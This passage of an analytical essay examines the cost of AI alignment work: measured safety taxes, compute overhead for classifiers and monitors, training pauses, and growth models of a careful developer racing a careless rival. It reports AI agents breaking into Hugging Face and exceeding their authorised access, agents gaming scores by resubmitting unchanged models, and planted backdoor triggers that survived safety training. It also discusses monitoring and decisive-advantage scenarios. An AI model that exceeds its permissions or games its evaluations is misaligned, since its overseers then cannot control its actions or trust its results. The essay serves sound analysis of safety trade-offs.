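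Supporters of this view count RLHF as a negative alignment tax. A related idea is the "alignment windfall", which is work that a company expects will both help align far more powerful AI and raise its own profits within a year. For example, a research assistant that splits a question into small steps is easier to oversee, and scientists may pay more for it because their reputations depend on the answers. Companies already look for profit, so showing them windfalls may achieve more than asking them to accept alignment taxes.

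AE Studio expects the remaining costs to fall as the cost of precision-guided weapons did when they went from million-dollar prototypes to affordable components. It lists ten studies in which techniques "often framed as 'safety measures'" also improved performance. The list is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the studies are about getting models to check, criticise or correct answers, which a developer with no interest in safety would also want. Another is about reducing an alignment tax, so it presupposes that there was one.

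A negative tax also may not favour the careful side, because a careless rival will adopt any technique that makes its models more useful and so earns it money. That may make the rival's systems less dangerous, but the careful side still has to pay for every precaution that doesn't make money. The difference in cost between the cheapest safe powerful AI and the cheapest dangerous one is therefore a better measure of the handicap than the average effect of alignment work on capability. That difference could be large even if most alignment research paid for itself.

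Critics add that today's training may not be the kind of alignment that matters later. RLHF teaches a model to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad, so naturally people like the result. Critics worry that later models will behave badly in ways people can't recognise, such as deliberately putting a very subtle flaw in a piece of software. Raters can't reward a model for leaving out a flaw they would never have noticed, and customers won't pay extra for its absence. Defenders of the negative tax reply that RLHF is only an early example, and that someone may find a technique that solves the deeper problem and is too profitable to ignore, though they admit that this is speculative.

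### What alignment training does to test scores

Early measurements were encouraging. OpenAI recovered most of the performance that InstructGPT had lost, and in 2022 Anthropic reported that its alignment training improved large models. As *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) summarises the pattern, on tests given without worked examples, RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

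The tax reappeared in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model, with 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, using a thousand examples of either flat refusals after a short fixed thought or refusals after a long chain of reasoning. The paper then measured the model's accuracy on mathematics and science questions and counted how many of a thousand harmful questions it answered harmfully.

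| | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on flat refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the flat refusals made the model safe but halved its accuracy, leaving it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The reasoned refusals reduced its accuracy by about 11%, close to the tax in the running example, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. A second model, given the reasoned refusals, lost eight points on the science test and became very slightly more harmful. A third lost only one point, but its safety improved less than the first model's. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was severe but the development tax was trivial, since the training took ten to fifteen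 minutes on eight chips.

This is probably close to a worst case. Huang and colleagues did the safety training after the reasoning training, using only refusals and no reasoning problems to help preserve reasoning ability. Later researchers have tried to protect that ability during safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

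Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning together. At each step, one calculation gives the direction in which to change the parameters for safety, g_s, and another gives the direction for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety direction:

g_s′ = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

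The corrected direction is at right angles to the reasoning direction, so an infinitely small step along it would not harm reasoning. Real steps are larger, so they can still affect reasoning, and these effects can add up, but the method limits them.

Average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely changed, going from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 64.8 at 7 billion and from 73.4 to 73.8 at 14 billion. For a model with 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report only a general-knowledge score, which fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93.

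Sun and colleagues' claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is too strong. The 7-billion model's score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8 to 33.7, though its average doesn't show this. Its refusal rate on harmless questions chosen because they resemble harmful ones also rose, from 4.7% to 22.3% with extra training to discourage such refusals and to 47.7% without it. Most customers seldom ask such questions, but a doctor or a security engineer may ask them often.

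*Thomson* (2026), a study of the continued training of frontier models, reports that its measure of realignment rose by roughly 75 points while general capability stayed within a point of its starting level. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that improving one must reduce the other.

Comparing finished models gives a rougher check. If safety greatly reduced capability, the safest models should be less capable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found no sign of this among the 19 models it added in 2026, where the correlation between capability and misalignment was close to zero. Models of similar capability differed widely in safety, with scores from 0.19 to 0.99 depending on the developer. However, rich developers may be able to afford both safety and capability, which would hide a tax. The result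 is also some evidence against the idea that safety simply comes with capability. More capable models tended to behave better in the original sample of 21 models, but not among the 19 newer ones, although the samples are too small to establish that anything changed.

### Safeguards that run all the time

Some safeguards require extra computation every time someone uses the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which separate, smaller models screen what users send and what the main model answers. Developers write rules for what content is harmful or acceptable, then generate training examples from them. Anthropic uses the approach against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

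The 2025 system needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced both figures. Anthropic started with a more thorough classifier that judges each answer together with the question, but this needed about 50% more computing power than the old system. It put a lighter classifier in front, so that the thorough one examined only about a tenth of the traffic. Together with faster software and newer models, this cut the classifiers' computing needs by a factor of 5.4. Anthropic then added checks that reuse calculations the main model makes anyway, which cut those needs by a further factor of eight.

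The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the thorough classifier and refuses one request in 2,000. If the 23% is the right baseline, the extra compute is now a little under 1% (23% × 1.5 ÷ 40). In the team's own tests, the final system also gave better protection. The two papers appeared a year apart, so this is good evidence that research can shrink a tax quickly.

OpenAI took on a new alignment tax in August 2026, when it expanded the monitoring of its own AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the safeguards take roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. They cover all training and evaluation that involves tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and all use of the more advanced Astra. The company hasn't disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors. If it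 monitored half, the tax on its total compute would be 10%.

Anthropic's classifiers guard against what users might do with a model, while OpenAI's monitoring guards against what the model might do by itself. OpenAI may well reduce the overhead of its monitoring too, but the sequence so far fits Leike's warning that such reductions might not last. Even if each tax is temporary, a developer at the frontier could always be bearing one.

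### Whether alignment gets cheaper

Leike also expected development taxes to be proportionally smaller for larger models. Canale proposes a way to measure this for each kind of failure separately. He supposes that the effort needed to keep a failure below a fixed rate grows with the model's size N as

B = aN^α

and compares it with a budget that grows in proportion to N. If α is below 1, alignment takes a shrinking share of the budget. With α = 0.6, a model ten times larger needs about four times the effort, and the share falls by 60%. With α = 1.15, it needs fourteen times the effort, and the share rises by about 40%.

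Using public data on small text classifiers, Canale estimated that the computing power needed to keep attacks below a 10% success rate grew with an exponent of 0.60. He then ran his own tests on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Correcting false answers took about the same effort at every size (an exponent of −0.05). The exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes the models expressed and 0.89 for correcting sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The sycophancy estimate was too uncertain to establish whether the true exponent is above or below 1.

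These results favour the optimists, but Canale raises two reservations. The exponents for false answers and risky attitudes rose towards 1 among the larger models. And if the total effort is a sum of several such terms, the fastest-growing one eventually dominates, so measurements on small models will tend to understate how hard the problem becomes. He makes no claim about today's most advanced systems, and the work is a single-author preprint.

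The alignment tax might also shrink because AI systems do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to two days. Each agent surveyed the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could then build on its own results and those of the other agents.

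The best method for each failure also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on an idea for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers tackled. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

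The evidence that the repaired models kept their other abilities is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow precise instructions. Eight of the ten winning methods maintained or raised the knowledge score, and seven maintained or raised the arithmetic score, where the largest drop was ten points. All ten lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

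Those methods passed because the tests were short. With 200 prompts, a score had to fall by more than roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear damage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Chance could explain any one of the ten falls, but it is a poor explanation for a fall in all ten cases. So the automated repairs were cheap to develop but probably made the models noticeably worse at following instructions exactly, which is what most customers want a model to do.

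### Pauses and their price

Delay is also an alignment tax, and in 2026 developers began to accept it openly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to deploy next. Fortune (2026) reported in August that this pause had lasted two weeks and that OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold.

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic reported in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,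 which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

If capability doubles every four months, a developer that pauses for two weeks misses about 0.12 doublings, and a rival that kept working would gain about 8% on it. The rival would gain about 6% from the eleven-day pause in September, and about 15% from the two pauses together. In the running example, a single two-week pause would reduce the careful side's advantage from 9:1 to about 8.3:1. If the careful side had to stop for two weeks in every four months, it would complete about 11.5% fewer doublings than its rival each year.

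These figures could be too high or too low. OpenAI says that the August pause did not halt all its research, and some work resumed under stronger controls. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that a significant number of projects would stay paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. The company was moving safety work first, so the delay may have fallen more heavily on capability research. The effect of a shelved release is harder to estimate, because the company loses sales but may still learn a good deal from having built the model.

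Some handicaps outlast the pauses. The monitoring continues, and The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no internet connection. Agents practise on stored copies of web pages instead. If that makes them worse at using the real web, the handicap will last as long as the policy does, though nobody has published a measurement of it.

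These costs may not all be due to caution. The Stack notes that better monitoring, alignment or security might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that had adopted these measures earlier would have paid their running costs sooner, but might have avoided both the August pause and the investigation, which outside experts told Fortune had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and part of that cost must have come from doing in a hurry what it could have done gradually.

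The September pause looks less like a result of carelessness. OpenAI had already strengthened its research systems, and during the pause its own test agents found previously unknown software flaws. An outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses. Even a developer that had been careful from the start would probably have had to pause to fix some of these.

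The contest between the two sides depends partly on whether a break-in would slow a careless rival at all. A break-in delays a company only if something makes it stop training, such as angry customers, a government or its own judgement. A rival indifferent to the damage could have kept training throughout, and an unaligned AI system gathering resources for itself has no reason to stop either.

Carelessness can hurt a developer even without outside pressure, by corrupting its own work. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. A developer that didn't check would mistake some of that luck for progress and build on it. In this experiment the damage would have been small, since only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. It could be much larger with agents that tried hard to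 avoid detection, which Chen and colleagues say theirs did not.

### Systems stronger than their overseers

All of these measurements concern systems whose behaviour people could still judge, using a benchmark, a rater or another model they trusted. The arguments about decisive gaps mostly concern systems that understand their work better than anyone overseeing them, and nobody has measured the tax for those systems.

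Canale planted a behaviour in his test models that appeared only in response to a secret trigger. Between 128 and 256 examples were enough to remove it when the trainers knew the trigger, but it survived safety training in four of the five model sizes when they didn't. The effort needed to correct a failure people can identify may therefore be a poor guide to the effort needed to correct one they can't.

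Canale also cites studies in which oversight succeeded less often as the gap between overseer and system widened, and in which weak supervisors drew out only part of a strong model's ability. The unused ability is itself a tax. If a developer lets its AI do only work that people can check, and they can check 90% of the useful work, the tax is 10%. If the next system is much better and they can check only half of its useful work, the tax rises to 50%, even though the developer is no more cautious.

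Automated researchers could help with the checking. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about sixty hours, Sonnet found a training recipe with only 2,400 examples that brought Opus to 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the two models were close in capability (156 against 158 on one index), and the audit covered the same ten known failures. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may show up only in work that lasts for days, so each experiment would take far longer and alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Automated researchers also have no benchmark to improve on for failures that no one has identified yet.

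## Whether the handicap slows growth or only lowers the level

A 10% alignment tax could set the careful side back eighteen days or make it lose the contest. The result depends on whether the tax slows growth, and on how strongly past progress in AI speeds up further progress. Economists have a standard equation for this kind of feedback, and several groups have tried to estimate its terms for AI research.

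The eighteen days are the constant delay from a level handicap in the running example. A rate handicap needs a model. The one used here is an illustration with invented numbers, and its results are arithmetic rather than forecasts. A stands for capability and dA/dt for the speed at which it grows:

dA/dt = (1 − τ) · c · A^φ

The constant c is research effort, which for now is the same on both sides. The tax τ is 0.1 for the careful side and zero for the rival. The exponent φ describes how much past progress speeds up further progress. At φ = 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling takes longer than the last if φ is below 1, and less time if φ is above 1.

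When the two sides start at the same level, the careful side follows the rival's path at 90% of the speed, so after ten years it is where the rival was after nine. How much that matters depends on how much progress the rival made in its tenth year.

### Slow, steady and explosive growth

If φ = 0.5, capability grows roughly with the square of time, so the careful side ends up with 0.9², or 81%, of the rival's capability. The delay keeps growing, from one year after ten years to two years after twenty, but the ratio settles because later years add proportionally less. The same is true for any φ below 1, with the ratio settling at (1 − τ)^(1/(1 − φ)). The loss is larger when φ is closer to 1, and at φ = 0.9 the careful side ends up with 35% of the rival's capability.

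At φ = 1 the ratio keeps changing, as with the longer development cycles described earlier. If the careful side starts nine times as capable, it loses its lead after about 32 rival doublings. At four months per doubling that takes ten and a half years, and by then the rival's capability has grown by a factor of 3.5 billion.

At φ = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so capability becomes infinite in a finite time. That can't happen in reality, but the equation still gives an idea of which side would reach the limits of the technology first. If the rival's first doubling takes four months, its capability becomes infinite after eight. A careful side that starts level and has a 10% tax needs almost nine months, and has grown only tenfold by month eight. But a careful side that starts R times as capable as the rival gets there first if R(1 − τ) is greater than 1, so with a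 10% tax any lead above 1.11 to 1 is enough. In the running example, where R is 9, the careful side gets there after about a month, during which the rival has grown by 14%.

When acceleration is milder, the careful side needs a larger lead, because being ahead adds less to its speed. For any φ above 1, it gets there first if R^(φ − 1) · (1 − τ) is greater than 1. At φ = 1.15, roughly the acceleration in the earlier example where each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the careful side has to start about twice as capable as its rival. At φ = 1.05, it has to start more than eight times as capable, so even a nine-to-one lead is barely enough.

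### Outspending the rival

In all these cases, the careful side's resources give it only a head start, after which both sides do the same amount of research. But a side with more people and chips would normally keep using them. If it puts R times as much effort into research as its rival, its speed rises by a factor of R^λ. The exponent λ is 1 if twice the effort produces twice the speed, and lower if some of the effort is wasted, for example because researchers repeat each other's work.

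At equal capability, the careful side grows faster than its rival if R^λ(1 − τ) is greater than 1, where R is the ratio of its research effort to the rival's. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the careful side needs more than about 1.23 times the rival's effort to grow faster. With nine times the effort, it grows 0.9 × √9 = 2.7 times as fast. The table compares a head start with a lasting advantage in research.

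| | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level start, equal effort | Careful side settles at 81% of the rival's capability | Careful side falls further behind for ever | Rival explodes when the careful side has grown tenfold |
| 9-to-1 start, equal effort afterwards | Lead disappears once the rival has grown 441-fold | Lead disappears once the rival has grown 3.5 billion times | Careful side explodes when the rival has grown by 14% |
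| Level start, nine times the effort (λ = 0.5) | Careful side settles at 7.3 times the rival's capability | Careful side pulls further ahead for ever | Careful side explodes when the rival has grown by about 60% |

Compounding favours whichever side is ahead after the tax, because the feedback that would turn a small handicap into a large gap would also enlarge a small net advantage. A careful side that can outspend its rival on research therefore has reason to welcome compounding. A head start alone is less reliable, since at φ = 0.5 a nine-to-one lead lasts for fewer than nine of the rival's doublings.

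The careful side could still waste its advantage by investing too little, because R counts only what each side spends on AI research. If it invested a tenth of its resources and the rival invested everything, as in Christiano's example, it would grow at 85% of the rival's speed (with λ = 0.5). The formula also assumes that the careful side's projects work as a single project, so how freely ideas spread between them may matter as much as what they spend. If nine careful companies, each as large as the rival, kept their results from one another, each would have an R of 1 and fall behind.

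The effect also depends on whether the tax reduces the speed of research or the resources that go into it. In the equation, alignment work reduces research speed by 10%. If it instead takes 10% of the people and chips, and λ is 0.5, research slows by only about 5%, because some of the lost effort would have been duplication. OpenAI accepted a 20% overhead for the models it monitors. If monitoring used 20% of a developer's research effort, research would slow by about 11% with the same λ.

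An alignment tax that takes a fixed amount of calendar time becomes a larger handicap as progress accelerates. If each generation of models needs twelve days of safety testing that AI can't shorten, the testing adds 10% to a four-month development cycle but 40% to a one-month cycle. A developer could therefore start with a small handicap to its growth rate and end with a large one without becoming more cautious.

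### Where growth has to stop

At φ = 1, the rival overtakes only after growth of about nine and a half orders of magnitude, and AI software may not be able to improve that much. In a follow-up study of how far a software explosion could go, Forethought puts the effective limits between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away.

If the limit is 6 orders of magnitude (a million times) above the rival's starting level, the careful side reaches it about five months before its rival, despite the tax. If the limit is 16 orders of magnitude above that level, the rival overtakes the careful side after ten and a half years and reaches the limit about nine and a half months earlier.

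In both cases the slower side eventually catches up, because the leader can't go any further. A rate handicap therefore does lasting damage only if the rival uses its advantage before growth ends. If the tax also lowers the level, the careful side stops at 90%.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a version of the equation that economists apply to innovation in general:

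growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is now the efficiency of AI software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, because doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Substituting A for E gives φ = 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

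*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before.

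The best data come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record their tests and estimate how much each change improves the program's play. Epoch AI converted the improvements into equivalent gains in computing time and used the number of tests as a measure of effort. Its estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1.

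For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, Epoch AI had data only on the average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing in the field. Its central estimates of r were all above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. The estimate for computer vision, which Eth and Davidson cite, was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. In the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.25 to 0.32, so the case for an explosion depends on software being unusually easy to improve.

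More recent estimates do not settle the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Its 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

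Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model separates efficiency, which determines how much research a given stock of chips can produce, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. Otherwise, either a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks without gains in efficiency, or the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research.

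Tadepalli estimated capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the spread in how long different tasks take people. His estimate of the returns was 3.45, so efficiency is more likely to be the constraint. A software explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

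The next table shows the effect of a 10% rate handicap under some of these estimates. It assumes that AI does all the research, both sides put in equal effort, λ is 0.5 and efficiency is the only constraint.

| Estimate | r | φ | Effect on the careful side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Epoch AI) | 0.83 | 0.90 | Ends up with 36% of the rival's capability |
| Recent AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 1.03 | Loses unless it starts 25 times as capable |
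| Three areas of AI research, low end (Chan and colleagues) | 1.2 | 1.08 | Loses unless it starts 3.5 times as capable |
| Computer vision (Eth and Davidson) | 1.4 | 1.14 | Loses unless it starts 2.1 times as capable |
| Three areas of AI research, high end (Chan and colleagues) | 1.9 | 1.24 | Loses unless it starts 1.6 times as capable |

An r slightly above 1 is the least favorable value for a careful side that relies on its head start, because it lets the gap grow without limit but gives the leader little extra speed. Tadepalli's central estimate is close to that value, and the running example's nine-to-one lead would not be enough there. But if the careful side also kept up nine times the rival's research effort, it would come out ahead in every row.

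### Waiting for chips and people

AIs that do research need chips both to think and to run experiments. If thinking can't easily replace experiments, a huge number of these AIs will spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour can replace each other in their basic model, but each needs the other in a second model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The data don't show which model is right. Chan and colleagues also consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones, and more research might improve their methods.

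The size of the bottleneck matters a great deal. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which a parameter, ρ, is more negative the harder it is to replace experiments with thinking. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. At ρ = −0.4, the same formula gives a limit of only about sixfold if thinking and experiments carry equal weight.

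Even a milder dependence on chips could stop an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose labour therefore accounts for a third of research effort and experiments for the rest. With a fixed stock of chips, better AI can expand only the labour, so the effective r falls to a third of its usual value, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to one of 0.4 to 0.63. A rate handicap then causes a limited loss instead of a growing one. If chips become the main constraint, an alignment tax on AI labour will hardly matter, and the side with more chips will have the advantage.

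People can also be a bottleneck, and the careful side may choose to accept a tighter one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

Tadepalli's model gives an idea of how much a permanent rule reserving some research tasks for people would limit a developer. Suppose the rule covers a tenth of the tasks. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can make up for another, the developer's research effort can never exceed about 370 times what its staff could produce without AI, however much AI it has. No developer is near that ceiling, so the rule would have little effect today.

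Later, a rule that keeps a tenth of the work at human speed could be decisive. A rival without the rule might have a φ above 1, while the careful developer, with its research effort capped, would have a φ below 1. The gap would then grow without limit, and even a fixed multiple of the rival's resources would not make up for it indefinitely. A 10% cut in speed is much less dangerous than this rule. The developer could relax the rule as it came to trust its AI, or let people review samples of the work instead of doing it themselves, but both options depend on the alignment research having succeeded.

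### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if developers stopped adding people and chips. They multiply three quantities, and if the product is above 1, the feedback sustains itself.

The first factor is how much software efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1 because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds around 6.5 points. The third is how much each point adds to research productivity. This has to be at least 15% for the product of the three factors to exceed 1.

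There is almost no direct evidence on that last figure, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, so the true product may be even lower.

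But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns are probably increasing. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

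Developers are using AI far more in their research. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

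These figures all measure use, and heavy use does not guarantee faster progress. If AI does a quarter of the work but the rest determines how long the project takes, AI may shorten it only slightly. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

If the feedback is still below the threshold, most of today's progress depends on developers adding people and chips. The steady doublings in the running example don't require φ = 1, because a technology with a lower φ can also double regularly if its developers keep increasing their effort. With φ below 1, a rate handicap produces a gap that stops growing.

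The size of that gap depends on the feedback. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, software efficiency triples each year, and both sides expand their effort equally. With no feedback from AI, a 10% cut in research speed eventually leaves the careful side with 81% of the rival's efficiency, a delay of about ten weeks. With feedback of 0.56, it ends up with 62%, a delay of just over five months. As the feedback approaches 1, the eventual loss approaches 100%. So if the 2026 calibration is roughly right, the tax delays the careful side by much more than eighteen days but doesn't yet compound without limit.

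The feedback could cross the threshold for a time and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of model development more than others. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, if low-level code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed. Once AI has improved the easy parts, the remaining parts limit overall progress.

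A rival that pulled ahead quickly would lose some of its lead once both sides reached the same bottleneck, but it might do a great deal before then. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics, and slower gains in messier fields. The rival could therefore be far ahead at writing software but only slightly ahead at running factories or persuading governments.

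## Whether copying and trade close the gap

In the growth equation, each side improves only through its own research. In practice, developers who fall behind also read the leader's papers, hire its staff, take its products apart and sometimes steal its files. If they do this fast enough, a careful side whose own research improves its systems 10% more slowly ends up a fixed distance behind its rival instead of falling further behind forever. Daniel Kokotajlo made one of the best-known arguments that a leader could keep increasing its lead despite such copying, but he later withdrew the argument's central step.

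### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even in a "soft takeoff". He used that term for Paul Christiano's picture of the future, which he accepted, as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo was responding to the many people who had concluded from this picture that no single project could dominate, because it would have to out-invent everyone else combined.

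He began with the history of war, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger, on the scale used for chess ratings, than the entire world of around 1910. A 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. On that estimate, a thirty-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, though no country ever had one. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

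He used a toy model to show how a project might get that far ahead. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them, and it can use everything published plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard is therefore ahead of every other project, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. It also makes slightly faster progress, so its hoard grows faster than anyone else's.

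Kokotajlo thought a leader could keep its secrets for a few years. Leakers and spies would still be human and work at about their present speed, and investors already tolerated years of losses from AI companies, so the leader wouldn't need to sell much. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb. England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he expected a company to leak much less than a whole economy.

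In his scenario, a leader's one-year head start shrinks to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50 years. Six months would match the thirty-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times faster than it was then.

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If research speeds up tenfold everywhere, the same 90 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead.

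He compares two projects that hoard all their discoveries to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp. The distance between the cars grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If the leading project instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

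Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, and that leads of this length are fairly common today, but he withdrew his argument that the leader could keep such a lead. He told a commenter that soft takeoff might still allow one project to dominate, but that the corrected argument supports nearly the opposite conclusion, because progress spread among many projects works against any single leader. He makes an exception for a company that does 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, which he thinks would probably gain a decisive advantage.

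Another commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". But a leader's hoard of extra ideas can grow while its percentage lead shrinks. A leader with 1,090 ideas to its follower's 1,000 has a hoard of 90 and is 9% ahead. If public research later brings the follower to 10,000 ideas and the leader's hoard grows to 200, the leader is only 2% ahead.

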